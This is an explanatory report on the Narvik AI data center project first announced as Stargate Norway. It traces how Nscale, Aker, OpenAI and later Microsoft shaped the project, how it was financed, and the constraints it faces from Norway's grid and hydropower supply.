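# Stargate Norway: The AI Data Center Project near Narvik

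## What was announced in July 2025

Stargate Norway is an AI data center project at Kvandal, just outside Narvik in northern Norway. In December 2026 it is still under construction, and *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) reports that three buildings are due for completion in 2027. The British company Nscale is now developing the project alone, and Microsoft has taken the capacity once meant for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

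On 31 July 2025, Nscale, the Norwegian investment company Aker and OpenAI announced the project as OpenAI's first data center initiative in Europe. The plan has since changed, and the name "Stargate Norway" has gone out of use. Seglsten (2026), in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*, calls the project "Nscale Narvik".

### The partners

Josh Payne founded Nscale in London in 2024. The company came out of Arkon Energy, which provided infrastructure for cryptocurrency mining. Its first working site was a hydropowered data center at Glomfjord, farther south on the Norwegian coast than Narvik. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* gives Glomfjord's capacity as 30 megawatts (MW). Data center size is usually measured in megawatts, meaning the electrical power a site can draw at one moment. Nscale's audited revenue for 2024 was $19.1 million, very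 small for a company proposing to build the Narvik project.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) calls Nscale a "neocloud", an industry term for a company that builds data centers mainly to rent out GPUs for AI. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips used to train and run AI models. They do many calculations in parallel and are expensive to buy and power. According to Aker Narvik Holding and Nscale's *Simplified notification of a concentration* (2025), a merger filing to the Norwegian Competition Authority, the provider installs the chips, charges each customer for the time used, and spreads their cost over several customers.

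Aker was founded in 1841, trades on the Oslo exchange, and is majority-owned by a holding company of its chairman, Kjell Inge Røkke. Its interests include energy, industrial software and krill fishing. According to the merger filing, it had no data center business anywhere. However, its subsidiary Aker Narvik Holding held stakes in nine companies that owned possible data center sites in the north, including Kvandal.

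OpenAI contributed the Stargate name, which it uses for its infrastructure projects. In May 2025 it started OpenAI for Countries, a program to take these projects abroad through partnerships with governments and local firms. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says the aim is to help interested governments build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U ...". The program's first site was in the United Arab Emirates, and its first in Europe was in Norway. OpenAI's partners in Norway, however, were two companies. On working with the government, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* says only that the company would "engage with government officials to explore opportunities for collaboration".

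The July announcement uses the word "sovereign" throughout. Sovereign compute is computing capacity that a country or region controls, though people disagree about what counts as control. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), published that September, uses the term for models that run on local machines for uses "where jurisdiction matters". This definition requires the computers to be local but leaves open who owns them.

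### Commitments and ambitions

Nscale (2025) published the announcement on its website, and Aker (2025) filed the same text with the Oslo exchange at 7 a.m., marked as inside information under EU market abuse rules. Aker's shares rose 11% that day to a two-year high before losing some of the gain (Solsvik and Buli, *OpenAI to build its first European data centre in Norway, with partners*, Reuters). Investors were trading on a text in which some plans were worded much more firmly than others.

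| Item | Figure | The companies' wording | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 20 MW, about $1 billion | "have committed" | Commitment by Nscale and Aker |
| Planned capacity | 230 MW | "is planned to deliver" | Plan, without a date |
| Expansion | 290 MW more | "ambitions to expand" | Ambition |
| Chips | 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026 | "will target to deliver" | Target, with a date |
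| OpenAI as a customer | None given | "welcomes the opportunity" | Expression of interest |

Only the spending in the first row had been committed, and it covers less than a tenth of the planned 230 MW. The headline figure of 100,000 GPUs is for the larger plan.

The companies set a deadline of the end of 2026 for the 100,000 GPUs but none for the power capacity. Meeting that deadline would have required roughly the whole 230 MW within seventeen months. Aker told Reuters that it was working with the local power producer Nordkraft to secure that much electricity. Its spokesperson would not give a cost beyond the initial commitment or a time frame for the extra capacity.

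Some accounts left out the hedges. Winston & Strawn's *Nscale Forms $1 Billion AI Data Center Joint Venture with Aker* (2025), a notice from one of the law firms that advised Nscale on the deal, states that the site will deploy both the 100,000 GPUs and the 230 MW by the end of 2026. By May 2026, completion had been delayed, according to National Technology News' *Nscale raises $790m for AI datacentre buildout in Norway*. The three buildings in Fenstad's report are due in 2027 and total 100 MW.

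The companies also called the site an "AI gigafactory", which could be confused with the European Union's €20 billion program of that name to subsidize very large AI facilities. In the announcement, they did not describe the site as part of that program. OpenAI said separately that it had submitted expressions of interest in joining consortia under the program.

The Norwegian site was small by the standards of OpenAI's other plans. Bloomberg's launch report, which the Deccan Chronicle ran in full as *OpenAI Launches Stargate In Europe With Norwegian Deal*, compared it with a 5,000 MW pledge in the Emirates and a 4,500 MW target in the United States.

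### OpenAI as a customer

An offtaker is a customer that contracts to buy what a facility produces, in this case computing capacity. Such contracts help pay for a project like Narvik. The companies wrote that the site could grow "as customer contracts are secured", and Aker later said that cash flow from its first big contract would support the construction spending.

In the announcement, OpenAI welcomed "the opportunity to be an initial offtaker with the option to scale over time", and it used the same words on its own site. This wording includes no quantity, price or term, and describes an opportunity to buy rather than a purchase.

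Press reports described OpenAI's commitment as firmer than the companies had. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Launches Stargate in Europe With Norwegian Deal* (2025) reported that OpenAI "has agreed to be an anchor customer", and Solsvik and Buli wrote that OpenAI would be the first customer of the first phase. Reporters may have heard more than the companies put in writing, but the companies' later statements fit a weaker commitment better. On 17 September, Aker (2025) announced that Microsoft had signed a "binding five-year customer agreement" for capacity at Narvik, language that nobody had used about OpenAI. Aker's October update on the venture (2025) described an "off-take agreement" with Microsoft and, in the same sentence, a "project" with OpenAI.

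In November, Investing.com reported in *Aker ASA posts strong Q3 results, expands AI and real estate investments* (2025) that OpenAI had signed only a letter of intent for about 10,000 GPUs, a tenth of the number in the July headline. Bloomberg reported the following April that OpenAI had never turned the letter into a contract. The impression left by the July announcement persisted, and Fenstad still named OpenAI as the customer in September 2026.

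### The joint venture and its equity

Nscale was to design and build the site, which would belong to a 50/50 joint venture between Nscale and Aker. Aker would hold its half through wholly owned subsidiaries after merging with Aker Horizons, its listed green-industry company and the parent of Aker Narvik Holding. The merger filing of 10 August covered three companies: Aker Narvik JV AS, Aker Narvik DC DA and Aker Narvik GPU DA. The last two names suggest that the partners meant to hold the data center and the chips in separate companies. The deal closed on 13 October 2025 under the name Aker Nscale. The venture kept that form for five months, until Aker (2026) announced that its share would roll up into Nscale.

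The partners committed about $1 billion to the 20 MW phase. More than $250 million of that was to be equity for the whole venture, split equally between them, so each would contribute more than $125 million. The remaining amount, up to $750 million, would presumably come mostly from borrowing, although the companies did not say.

Several outlets reported the funding differently. Converge Digest and Datacenter Forum both said each partner was contributing $250 million of equity. Global Construction Review's *OpenAI, Nscale and Aker to build massive 'Stargate' datacentre in Norway* says each is committing about $500 million, of which $250 million is equity. The Bloomberg text in the Deccan Chronicle gave the highest figure, about $1 billion from each, which would make the first phase a $2 billion project. The confusion comes partly from the companies' own wording, since "both parties have committed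 approximately USD 1 billion" could mean jointly or each until the equity clause clarifies it. ITPro's *OpenAI is teaming up with Nscale and Aker* avoided the error by keeping the original wording.

The partners' combined $250 million in equity covers about a quarter of the first phase. If each had committed $250 million, equity would cover half. The project therefore depends far more on lenders, and on customers whose contracts would reassure those lenders.

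### What the figures imply

The companies gave no cost for the full site and no GPU count for the first phase. This report estimates both from the numbers they did give.

If 230 MW serves 100,000 GPUs, each GPU accounts for 2.3 kilowatts. That is more than the chip itself draws, because it includes a share of the cooling, the networking and everything else on the site. If 20 MW costs $1 billion, each megawatt costs $50 million. Applying those two rates to each size under discussion gives:

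| Size | Power | GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 20 MW | about 8,700 | $1 billion |
| Planned campus | 230 MW | 100,000 | $11.5 billion |
| Campus with the further 290 MW | 520 MW | about 226,000 | $26 billion |
| Ten times 100,000 GPUs | 2,300 MW | 1,000,000 | $115 billion |

These numbers are rough, especially the costs. The partners did not break the $1 billion down into buildings, power equipment and chips. A first phase often includes spending on things that later phases share, such as roads and grid connections, so $11.5 billion may be too high for the campus as planned. In the launch video, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, named the GB300, the company's AI system at the time. A later system would change both rates, because chip prices and power needs change from one generation to the next.

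Though rough, the estimate shows that little of the project was funded in July 2025: about 8,700 of 100,000 GPUs, and $1 billion of roughly $11 billion. OpenAI's later letter of intent was for about 10,000 GPUs, which works out to 23 MW, roughly the size of the first phase.

A second misreading concerns the companies' statement that the Kvandal site "alone has the potential to scale tenfold in future phases". Solsvik and Buli counted the tenfold growth from the 100,000 processors, and ITPro left the same impression. That would mean a million GPUs and about 2,300 MW, more than four times what the site would have even if every stated ambition were met. The companies did not specify their starting point, but the sentence directly follows the one about the 20 MW first phase, and only that phase fits their other numbers. Ten times 20 MW is 200 MW, close to the planned 230 MW. On that reading,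 the tenfold growth refers to the 230 MW plan rather than a further expansion.

### What Norway and Europe stood to gain

Norwegian start-ups and researchers were to have priority access to the computing power. Surplus capacity would go to public and private users in the United Kingdom, the Nordic countries and northern Europe. Nscale and OpenAI worded both promises slightly differently. Nscale wrote that the two owners "will also offer" priority access, while OpenAI wrote that they "will also work to provide" it. OpenAI sounded more certain about the surplus, stating that it would become available, while Nscale only expected it to.

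Neither company said how much capacity the priority covered, what Norwegian users would pay, or when access would begin. Aker and Nscale made the promise and OpenAI only reported it, so its value depended on how much capacity the owners had left after signing paying customers. The offer of surplus capacity was weaker still, because it covered only what those customers left, and a tenant that rented the whole site would leave none.

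The companies also said the project would work with academic institutions in the region on AI research and bring "significant activity and a long-term operational presence" to the Narvik area, but they did not say how many jobs it would create. Waste heat from the GPUs would go to nearby low-carbon businesses, which the companies did not name. Aker and Nscale would also become OpenAI customers, using its models on machines in Norway.

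## How Microsoft replaced OpenAI, and who pays for the site

### Microsoft's first contract

Microsoft was already a customer at Narvik when OpenAI dropped out. It signed a binding five-year agreement with Nscale and Aker on 17 September 2025, seven weeks after the July announcement. Aker valued the contract at about $6.2 billion and expected deliveries in stages from 2026. Nscale and Aker signed it themselves because their joint venture did not formally exist yet.

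A month later, Nscale (2025) said the Narvik site would have about 52,000 GB300 GPUs, as part of a deal with Microsoft for roughly 200,000 GPUs at four sites. The other sites were in Texas (104,000 GPUs), at Loughton in Essex, England (23,000), and at Sines in Portugal (12,600).

Neoclouds usually charge by the GPU-hour, meaning one GPU for one hour. Over the five-year contract (43,800 hours), 52,000 GPUs would supply about 2.28 billion GPU-hours. At $6.2 billion, that implies a rough price of $2.70 per GPU-hour, or $119,000 per GPU over five years.

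The estimate assumes that all the money pays for those GPUs, that Microsoft has each one for five full years, and that it pays for every hour, even when the chip is idle. The second assumption is doubtful because the chips arrive in stages. If the five years start with the first delivery and the average GPU arrives a year later, the price rises to $3.40 an hour. If some of the money pays for storage or support, the GPUs alone cost less.

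Based on Nscale's figures for its other sites, this contract would use about half of the Narvik campus's planned 230 MW. Nscale planned about 240 MW for the 104,000 GPUs in Texas and 50 MW for the 23,000 at Loughton, which is 2.2 to 2.3 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, Narvik's 52,000 GPUs would need 113 to 120 MW.

That half would cost $5.7 to $6 billion at $50 million per megawatt, the rate implied by the first phase. Microsoft's payments would then barely cover construction and chips, leaving almost nothing for electricity, staff and interest. The true cost is probably lower, but the margin still looks thin, and the owner's profit may depend on what it can charge for five-year-old chips once the contract ends.

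### The end of the joint venture

Eight days after the Microsoft contract, Aker became a shareholder in its partner, Nscale. Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) reported that Aker would invest $285 million for a 9.3% stake, partly in cash and partly in the land for the data center. That price valued Nscale at about $3.1 billion.

At that point, Aker was to own half of the joint venture directly, and it owned 9.3% of the company that would hold the other half. Together, these stakes came to about 55% of the site's profits or losses.

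In March 2026, the partners agreed to fold the joint venture into Nscale, leaving Aker as a shareholder in the whole company. That month, Nscale raised $2 billion in a round led by Aker and the investment firm 8090 Industries (Nscale, 2026). Nscale's new valuation was $14.6 billion, nearly five times its valuation when Aker invested six months earlier.

The change moved Aker's risk from one building site to a company with several. Under the joint venture, Aker would have borne half of the loss if Narvik had run late or Microsoft had stopped paying. Problems in Texas would have affected it only through its smaller stake in Nscale. Now a delay at Narvik costs Aker much less, but Aker depends on Nscale's ability to finance and finish projects on two continents. Aker also presumably lost the power to block decisions about the site, which minority shareholders usually don't have.

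Aker had good reasons to accept this. Half of a single data center with one large customer is a concentrated investment and much harder to sell than shares in a listed company. Aker would have to wait to sell, though. According to *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026), nearly all of Nscale's existing investors are expected to accept a ban on selling for 180 days after a listing.

Nscale did keep a Norwegian partner to run the site day to day. It formed Nordscale Operations with the local energy group Nordkraft, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*.

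### OpenAI's exit

On 14 April 2026, Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft had expanded its agreement. In 2027, Narvik would get more than 30,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, the generation after the GB300. Nscale gave no price and did not mention OpenAI.

Bloomberg reported the next day that Microsoft was renting capacity "initially intended for OpenAI", which had discussed running its workloads at Narvik but had not reached an agreement with Nscale. OpenAI emphasized instead that it would rent capacity through Microsoft.

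Both accounts can be true, since Bloomberg was describing a contract that OpenAI never signed and OpenAI was describing where it would get its computing instead. Under the July 2025 plan, OpenAI would have paid the joint venture. Under the arrangement OpenAI described, it pays Microsoft, and Microsoft pays Nscale and still owes the rent if OpenAI needs less computing than it expected.

OpenAI's models could therefore still run at Narvik. But a cloud company normally decides which of its data centers serves which customer, and Microsoft has other uses for the site. Jon Tinter, who runs business development at Microsoft, said in Nscale's announcement that the expansion would serve Microsoft's customers as demand grew across Europe.

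The 30,000 Rubin GPUs are almost certainly in addition to the 52,000 GB300s. Nscale wrote that the agreement "adds" them, and Bloomberg called them "additional" and said they built on the $6.2 billion commitment. Both orders would also fit within the site's planned 230 MW, even if a Rubin GPU needed 50% more power than a GB300. If the GB300s take 120 MW, about 110 MW remains, or 3.7 kilowatts for each Rubin GPU. Microsoft would then have about 82,000 GPUs at Narvik, fewer than the 100,000 in the July headline but perhaps enough to use most of the site's power.

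It is less clear whether the first 52,000 GPUs will still be GB300s. Nscale did not mention them or suggest replacing them in its April announcement. However, it had promised the first deliveries for 2026, and the three buildings under construction are due in 2027, when Rubin systems are also due at the site. Microsoft may prefer the newer chips by then. A swap would change the number of GPUs, their power needs and probably the price, so the $2.70 estimate applies only to the contract as announced.

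### The $790 million loan

Four weeks after Microsoft's expansion, Nscale (2026) announced $790 million of committed debt for Narvik. The lenders are four commercial banks (ABN AMRO, DNB, Nordea and SEB) and Eksfin, Norway's state export-credit agency, so the Norwegian state is carrying part of the risk. Nscale did not say how much each lender had committed.

The loan includes an accordion, which lets Nscale ask to borrow another $790 million later on similar terms, though the lenders have not committed to provide it. This money would fund a further 115 MW. Since that is half of the campus's 230 MW, the committed loan probably covers the first half and the accordion the second.

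If so, the loan covers only a small part of the cost. The accordion is $6.9 million per megawatt, compared with the $50 million per megawatt that the first phase implied for everything including chips. A loan of that size could pay for much of the buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, but Nscale needs other money for the GPUs. Some may come from a $1.4 billion loan, secured by GPUs, that Nscale signed in February 2026 to finance clusters across Europe. The rest would have to come from money that Nscale raises for the company as a whole.

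| Date | Type of money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Sale of shares | $1.1 billion | Whole company |
| February 2026 | Loan against GPUs | $1.4 billion | Clusters across Europe |
| March 2026 | Sale of shares | $2 billion | Whole company |
| May 2026 | Bank and Eksfin loan | $790 million | Narvik |
| May 2026 | Accordion, uncommitted | $790 million | Another 115 MW at Narvik |
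| September 2026 | Convertible financing | $3.36 billion | Whole company |

Telecompaper also reported a $900 million revolving credit facility, which Nscale can draw on and repay as it needs, for expansion in the United States, Europe and Asia-Pacific.

Lenders care about the offtaker because its rent repays their loans. Nscale was losing money, so a bank could not rely on the company's other earnings. The site is not ideal collateral either, because GPUs lose value quickly and a half-finished data center in the Arctic has few obvious buyers. A binding contract with Microsoft gives the lenders a claim, through Nscale, on payments from one of the world's most profitable companies.

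Microsoft's first contract is worth an average of $1.24 billion a year, so eight months of rent would cover the whole $790 million loan. The lenders are somewhat less secure than this suggests, because Nscale must also pay for power and staff and repay whoever finances the chips. OpenAI's letter of intent did not oblige anyone to pay. National Technology News and The Next Web (2026) noted that the loan followed the Microsoft agreement, and Nscale probably could not have borrowed on these terms with OpenAI's letter alone.

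Microsoft's credit does not protect the lenders against delay, however. Cash from the contract is meant to help fund construction, but it depends on Nscale delivering working GPUs. Until then, lenders and shareholders must cover the cost. They also face counterparty risk, the risk that the other side of a contract fails to perform, and Nscale is the weaker counterparty.

### Nscale's stock-market filing

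The best evidence on Nscale's financial condition is the Form S-1 it filed on 18 September 2026 as part of its plan to sell shares in New York (Nscale, 2026). A company must set out its accounts, contracts and risks in this form before selling shares to the American public. Rijo reports that Nscale lost $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026. The direct cost of providing its services alone was $189.6 million, more than its revenue.

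Nscale reported $103.4 billion of active and contracted business at the end of August. That was double the figure reported four weeks earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing*. Most of the increase must have come from a contract worth up to $44.6 billion that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, signed in August for a site in West Virginia.

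According to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips*, only $2.6 billion (2.5%) of Nscale's $103.4 billion in customer contracts was active, and about 25,000 (5%) of 461,000 GPUs were running. The $103.4 billion covers the full terms of the contracts, and Nscale earns it only after it has bought, installed and switched on the equipment. Because the Narvik buildings were unfinished, the 82,000 GPUs for Microsoft there were almost certainly not among those running.

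A large gap is normal for a young company that signs contracts before it builds. That order suits lenders, who would worry more about empty data centers. The danger is that Nscale must expand its running fleet about eighteenfold, mostly with borrowed money, to collect what its customers have agreed to pay.

Nscale also has few customers. Microsoft's agreements allow for payments of up to $43.8 billion through 2033, and Microsoft and Anthropic together account for about 85% of the total contract value. The first Narvik contract is about a seventh of Microsoft's share. 金融界's *1034亿美元合同，微软(MSFT.US)和Anthropic合计占85%* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reports that Microsoft provided about 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. One customer, which Nscale did not name, provided 52% in the first half of 2026.

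Nscale's reliance on Microsoft helps Narvik because Microsoft has the means to pay and a reason to want Nscale to survive. But if Microsoft cut back elsewhere, Nscale would have less income to support Narvik, even if the Narvik contract were untouched. Aker took on this risk when it exchanged its half of the Narvik site for a share of Nscale.

Nscale has a short and mixed delivery record. EconoTimes reports that Nscale's data center at Glomfjord was six months behind schedule in October because of cooling leaks, local regulations and construction delays. Glomfjord is separate from Narvik and much smaller, with 6.4 MW of a planned 30 MW running for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Some coverage called it Nscale's "flagship" Norwegian site, so readers could mistake it for Narvik. The delay still matters for Narvik because Nscale's customer contracts include delivery milestones and penalties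 for missing them.

Nscale updated its figures on 12 November. Dina (2026), in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*, reports that active contracts had risen to about $6.4 billion, out of a total of $105.8 billion. Revenue for the first nine months was $307.5 million, more than half of it from July to September. Nscale lost $1.69 billion over the same nine months.

Debt had grown much faster, from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion at the end of September. At the end of June, seven weeks after announcing the $790 million loan for Narvik, Nscale had therefore drawn little or none of it. A committed loan is a promise to lend, and the borrower usually draws the money as construction proceeds.

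Nvidia's role had also grown. It supplies the chips, owns shares in Nscale, and had committed $2 billion of the September convertible financing, which can later convert into shares. The first filing had disclosed only $1 billion of this. Part of the money for sites like Narvik therefore comes from Nscale's chip supplier. Nvidia has not promised Nscale priority on chips or good prices.

### Microsoft's retreats at Loughton and in Texas

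In October 2026, the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had pulled out of Loughton, which was to be Nscale's first British data center. According to *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026), authorities had told Nscale not to expect power there until the 2030s. The Telegraph gave no reason for Microsoft's decision, but Seglsten attributes it to the power delay. An Nscale spokesman said that the "unfortunate London-wide grid issue has no impact on our other contracts".

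A second retreat followed on 5 November. Citing the Financial Times, Seglsten reported that Microsoft had turned down an option to more than double its contract in Texas. The option was reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars.

On the same day, Nscale corrected its October 2025 announcement, saying it had been wrong to describe Microsoft as "holding an option on a second phase of 700MW" in Texas. This is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times report, since Microsoft could not have turned down an option it did not hold. Perhaps the two companies had discussed an expansion on terms that fell short of a formal option. Either way, Nscale had publicly counted on Microsoft for a second phase and has no commitment for it.

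Aker tried to reassure investors. Tech.eu's *Microsoft "minor contract" loss, says Nscale key investor* (2026) reported its chief executive's view that the lost contract was minor. The report came a day before the Texas news, so he was presumably talking about Loughton. "Minor" is a fair description of the contract's size, since Loughton's 23,000 GPUs were about 5% of the 461,000 in the September filing, and Nscale's contract total was higher in November than before Microsoft left.

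But Microsoft's reason for leaving matters more to Narvik than the size of the contract. If Seglsten is right, Microsoft left because the site could not get power in time. Aker described Narvik's grid capacity as "secured" when Microsoft signed in 2025, so Narvik should not have the same problem if that description holds. Microsoft's decision not to expand at Nscale's Texas site is more relevant to Narvik's later growth, because the 290 MW that may be added to the planned 230 MW would need a customer.

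The retreats came at a bad time for the listing. Nscale had hoped to raise as much as $3 billion as soon as October, and Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, saw the loss of Loughton as a threat to that plan. Investors were already nervous because shares in CoreWeave, a larger American neocloud, had fallen 25% in a week, and the Australian company Firmus had abandoned its own listing. In mid-November Nscale was still amending its prospectus, where it warned that it would "require additional capital". The West Virginia site alone needs at least $30 billion more, ten times the most Nscale had hoped to raise from the listing.

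Microsoft's contracts for Narvik appear to be intact. When Seglsten reported on the Texas decision, he still described the site as being built in collaboration with Microsoft.

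## Hydropower, the grid and construction at Narvik

### Why electricity is cheap in the north

The partners chose Kvandal largely for its electricity. In the July 2025 announcement, Nscale said abundant hydropower, low local demand and limited transmission capacity kept prices "well below the European average".

Power is cheap in northern Norway largely because transmission out of the region is limited. Norway has five electricity price zones, and the northern one is NO4. While the lines between two zones have room, traders send power from the cheaper zone to the more expensive one, and the prices converge. Once the lines out of NO4 are full, producers have to sell the remaining power in the north, and its price falls. Southern Norway has cables to Britain and the continent, so its prices follow prices there more closely. A data center in the north avoids the bottleneck because it uses the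 power locally and sends its output south over optical fiber.

The companies did not say how large the discount is, and it changes with rainfall, reservoir levels and the state of the lines. Nscale has covered some of this risk through a power purchase agreement, a contract to buy electricity for years ahead. According to Vattenfall, the Swedish state-owned utility that signed it, the agreement covers a significant part of the first phase's needs from 2027 to 2031. Such contracts usually fix or limit the price, which would suit a company whose income from Microsoft is also set for five years.

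### How much power the site would use

One megawatt used continuously for a year is 8,760 megawatt-hours (MWh), so 230 MW would use about 2 terawatt-hours (TWh, or million MWh). Real use would be lower because a data center seldom draws its maximum. *Dette burde vært sommerens store nyhet* (Viseth, 2026) takes a ratio of 6,900 MWh per megawatt from Nscale's grid applications, which implies an average load of 79% of maximum. Viseth's figures also imply that Norway uses roughly 140 TWh a year.

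| Capacity | Running flat out | At Nscale's ratio | Share of Norwegian use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 MW, planned campus | 2.0 TWh | 1.6 TWh | 1.1–1.4% |
| 520 MW, with the hoped-for expansion | 4.6 TWh | 3.6 TWh | 2.6–3.3% |
| 1,800 MW, all Nscale's applications in Nordland county | 15.8 TWh | 12.4 TWh | 9–11% |

The campus's power demand is small for Norway but large for the region. Electricity consumption north of Svartisen, a glacier near the Arctic Circle, is now about 1,500 MW, according to Hamar (2026) in *Norge har kraften, men kan ikke si når den er tilgjengelig*. The planned campus would add 15% to that, and the expanded campus 35%.

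### What cheap power is worth

Microsoft's first contract probably needs up to 120 MW, or about 1.05 million MWh a year. If power at Narvik cost €50 per MWh less than at a rival European site, the saving would be about €53 million a year. At $1.15 to the euro, that is $60 million, or 5% of the $1.24 billion that Microsoft would pay in an average year.

Microsoft's payments would add up to that saving in 18 days. Treating those payments as lost overstates the cost of a short delay, because a late start may only postpone them. Interest gives a more cautious estimate. If the chips and buildings cost $6 billion and Nscale pays 8% on the money, each month of delay after the equipment is bought costs $40 million. Six weeks of delay would then cancel a year's savings from cheap power, before counting penalties or the aging of the chips.

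So a site with expensive power that can connect to the grid this year can be a better choice than one with cheap power but no connection date. Cheap power still matters a lot for profit. It would save about $300 million over five years, and under the rough estimate of construction costs, only $200–500 million of Microsoft's $6.2 billion would remain for everything else.

Hamar, an account manager at Octave, argues that developers care more about the connection date than the price. Hamar cites Stian Jenssen, the head of Nscale's Scandinavian business, who has said that the company's project in Portugal could have gone to Narvik if power had been available. Nscale is asking for more grid capacity, so Jenssen has an interest in saying this.

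Better evidence comes from the Icelandic company Atnorth, which gave up reservations for 50, 46 and 30 MW. Atnorth said connection was taking too long (Sævold, 2026, *Dropper flere datasenterplaner i Norge*). However, the sites were in eastern and inland Norway, so Atnorth was not turning down NO4's prices.

### The grid queue

Statnett, the state-owned company that runs Norway's transmission grid, reserves capacity for large new users and keeps a queue for the rest. Evertiq's *Norge stoppar ytterligare datacenter från att ansluta till elnätet* (2026) gives its figures for data centers in November 2026:

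| Status | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Connected | 800 MW |
| Reserved | 4,200 MW |
| In the queue | 9,100 MW |
| Further requests | 18,000 MW |

These add up to 32,100 MW, while Norway's peak consumption is just over 25,000 MW. Developers will never build most of this, since some apply for several sites and expect to use one or two. But the reservations alone, at 4,200 MW, would multiply today's connected capacity by six.

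Nscale has reserved 230 MW at Kvandal. Fenstad reports that it has also applied for 1,000 MW on Helgeland, in southern Nordland, and 140 MW at Ballangen, in Narvik municipality. The Helgeland site, at Hemnes, would need nearly the full capacity of Norway's largest power plant. Valle (2026) points out in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* that other applicants would have to drop out first.

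Growth at Narvik is also in doubt. According to Hamar, Statnett paused reservations for large new industrial loads north of Svartisen on 22 April 2026 to protect security of supply. It had already reserved 1,150 MW there, with another 1,100 MW in the queue. The 290 MW expansion therefore has no date, and Ballangen is in the same area. Hemnes is farther south, so the April decision did not apply to it, but the national pause that followed in November did.

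### Objections to using the surplus

Power is cheap in NO4 because the area has more than it can use or export. The most basic objection to the energy case is that if Nscale and others use up this surplus, the price will rise for everyone who buys at the market rate. The 1,150 MW reserved in the north would amount to about 10 TWh a year if used continuously at full capacity. Nscale's agreement with Vattenfall may protect it from some of the increase, but its neighbors do not have that contract.

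A yearly surplus also does not guarantee enough grid capacity on the coldest winter day, when households and factories need the same lines, so Statnett can refuse new loads even in a region with spare electricity. More transmission would ease the problem, but lines to the south would also let more power leave the region and narrow its price discount.

Viseth quotes Jenssen's answer that if Norway does not use the capacity, the value created may end up in Sweden. Electricity can cross the border, so this is a fair reply to people who would rather leave the surplus unused. But it does not address the needs of a Norwegian factory waiting for the same connection, or settle whether a data center is the best use of the power, given how few permanent jobs these sites create.

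Opposition has been mostly local so far. Viseth compares it to the resistance to wind power and sees a direct link, since opponents of wind power fear that data centers will create demand for more wind farms.

### Norway's pause on data centers

On 9 November 2026, Statnett stopped granting new grid reservations to data centers until 1 August 2027 at the latest. It also stopped taking new applications for technical approval, which a facility needs before it connects. Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026) adds that the pause covers pending applications to connect directly to the 420-kilovolt grid, the highest-voltage part of the network.

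Statnett's immediate concern is sudden changes in data centers' power demand. Thousands of GPUs working on one job can start or stop together, making a site's demand jump or collapse within moments. Protective equipment may also switch a data center to backup power during a brief voltage dip. If several large sites do this at once, the grid suddenly has far more generation than demand. Statnett is therefore writing rules on how fast a site may change its consumption and when it may disconnect. Nscale Norway told Statnett in its consultation response, *Høringsinnspill for oppdatering av NVF*, that such rules directly affect the design and operation of its data centers.

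Existing connections and facilities that already have technical approval can continue during the pause. Statnett may also accept some smaller projects and some that are close to opening. A reservation alone does not exempt a project. Sævold (2026) reports in *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen* that only 6 of the 24 reservations with connection dates before 1 August are exempt.

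For Narvik, the 230 MW reservation is therefore only as secure as its technical approval. The project does have a license from the energy regulator, NVE (2025), for transformers, substations and the cables connecting the site to the grid, but that is a separate permission. If the campus lacks Statnett's approval and does not get an exception, the buildings could be ready before their power is. An eight-month wait is "an eternity in the AI industry", the IT veteran Haakon Bryhni told Sævold (2026), in *Forvirret av datasenter-frysen?*

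The government is also preparing a licensing system, due by autumn 2027, after officials warned of a power shortage within a few years. The system is meant to favor data centers that serve the public interest. Cryptocurrency miners are unlikely to get licenses, according to *New data center licensing aims to preserve power supplies* (Norway's News in English, 2026). *Nkom-rapport* (Sævold, 2026) found that four such miners used about 40% of the electricity that Norwegian data centers consumed in 2025.

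Ministers are friendlier to AI and count access to AI computing among the possible public benefits. It is unclear whether a site rented to Microsoft to serve customers across Europe would provide such a benefit, and the answer matters for Nscale's next projects.

The industry's main complaint is that the government blames the queue without doing anything to shorten it. Reynir Johannesson, who leads the trade group Norsk datasenterindustri, said in Digi.no's *Dobbel datasenterbrems vekker reaksjoner* (2026) that Poland had cut its queue by 90% in a few months by requiring applicants to pay a deposit. He also warned that developers would build in other countries. A deposit would remove speculative applications more quickly than licensing, but it would favor the richest applicants, and the government wants to choose projects by their usefulness.

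### Cooling and waste heat

Almost all the electricity that enters a data center leaves as heat. Nscale expects to use direct-to-chip liquid cooling, in which liquid flows through a metal plate on each chip, absorbs heat and carries it to a heat exchanger. There the liquid heats a separate supply of water without mixing with it, then returns to the chips. Liquid carries far more heat than air, so liquid cooling suits densely packed GPUs.

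In 2026 Nscale proposed sending the data center's waste heat to the Herjangsfjord, a few kilometers from the site. Norconsult's *Detaljreguleringsplan for Kjølevannsanlegg Bjerkvik* (2026), a planning document from Nscale's engineering consultants, describes two or three buried pipes, each 1.2–1.4 meters wide, that would carry water in a closed loop between Kvandal and the shore. The loop would absorb heat from the data center's own cooling system at Kvandal and pass it to seawater at the shore. The seawater would then return to the fjord slightly warmer.

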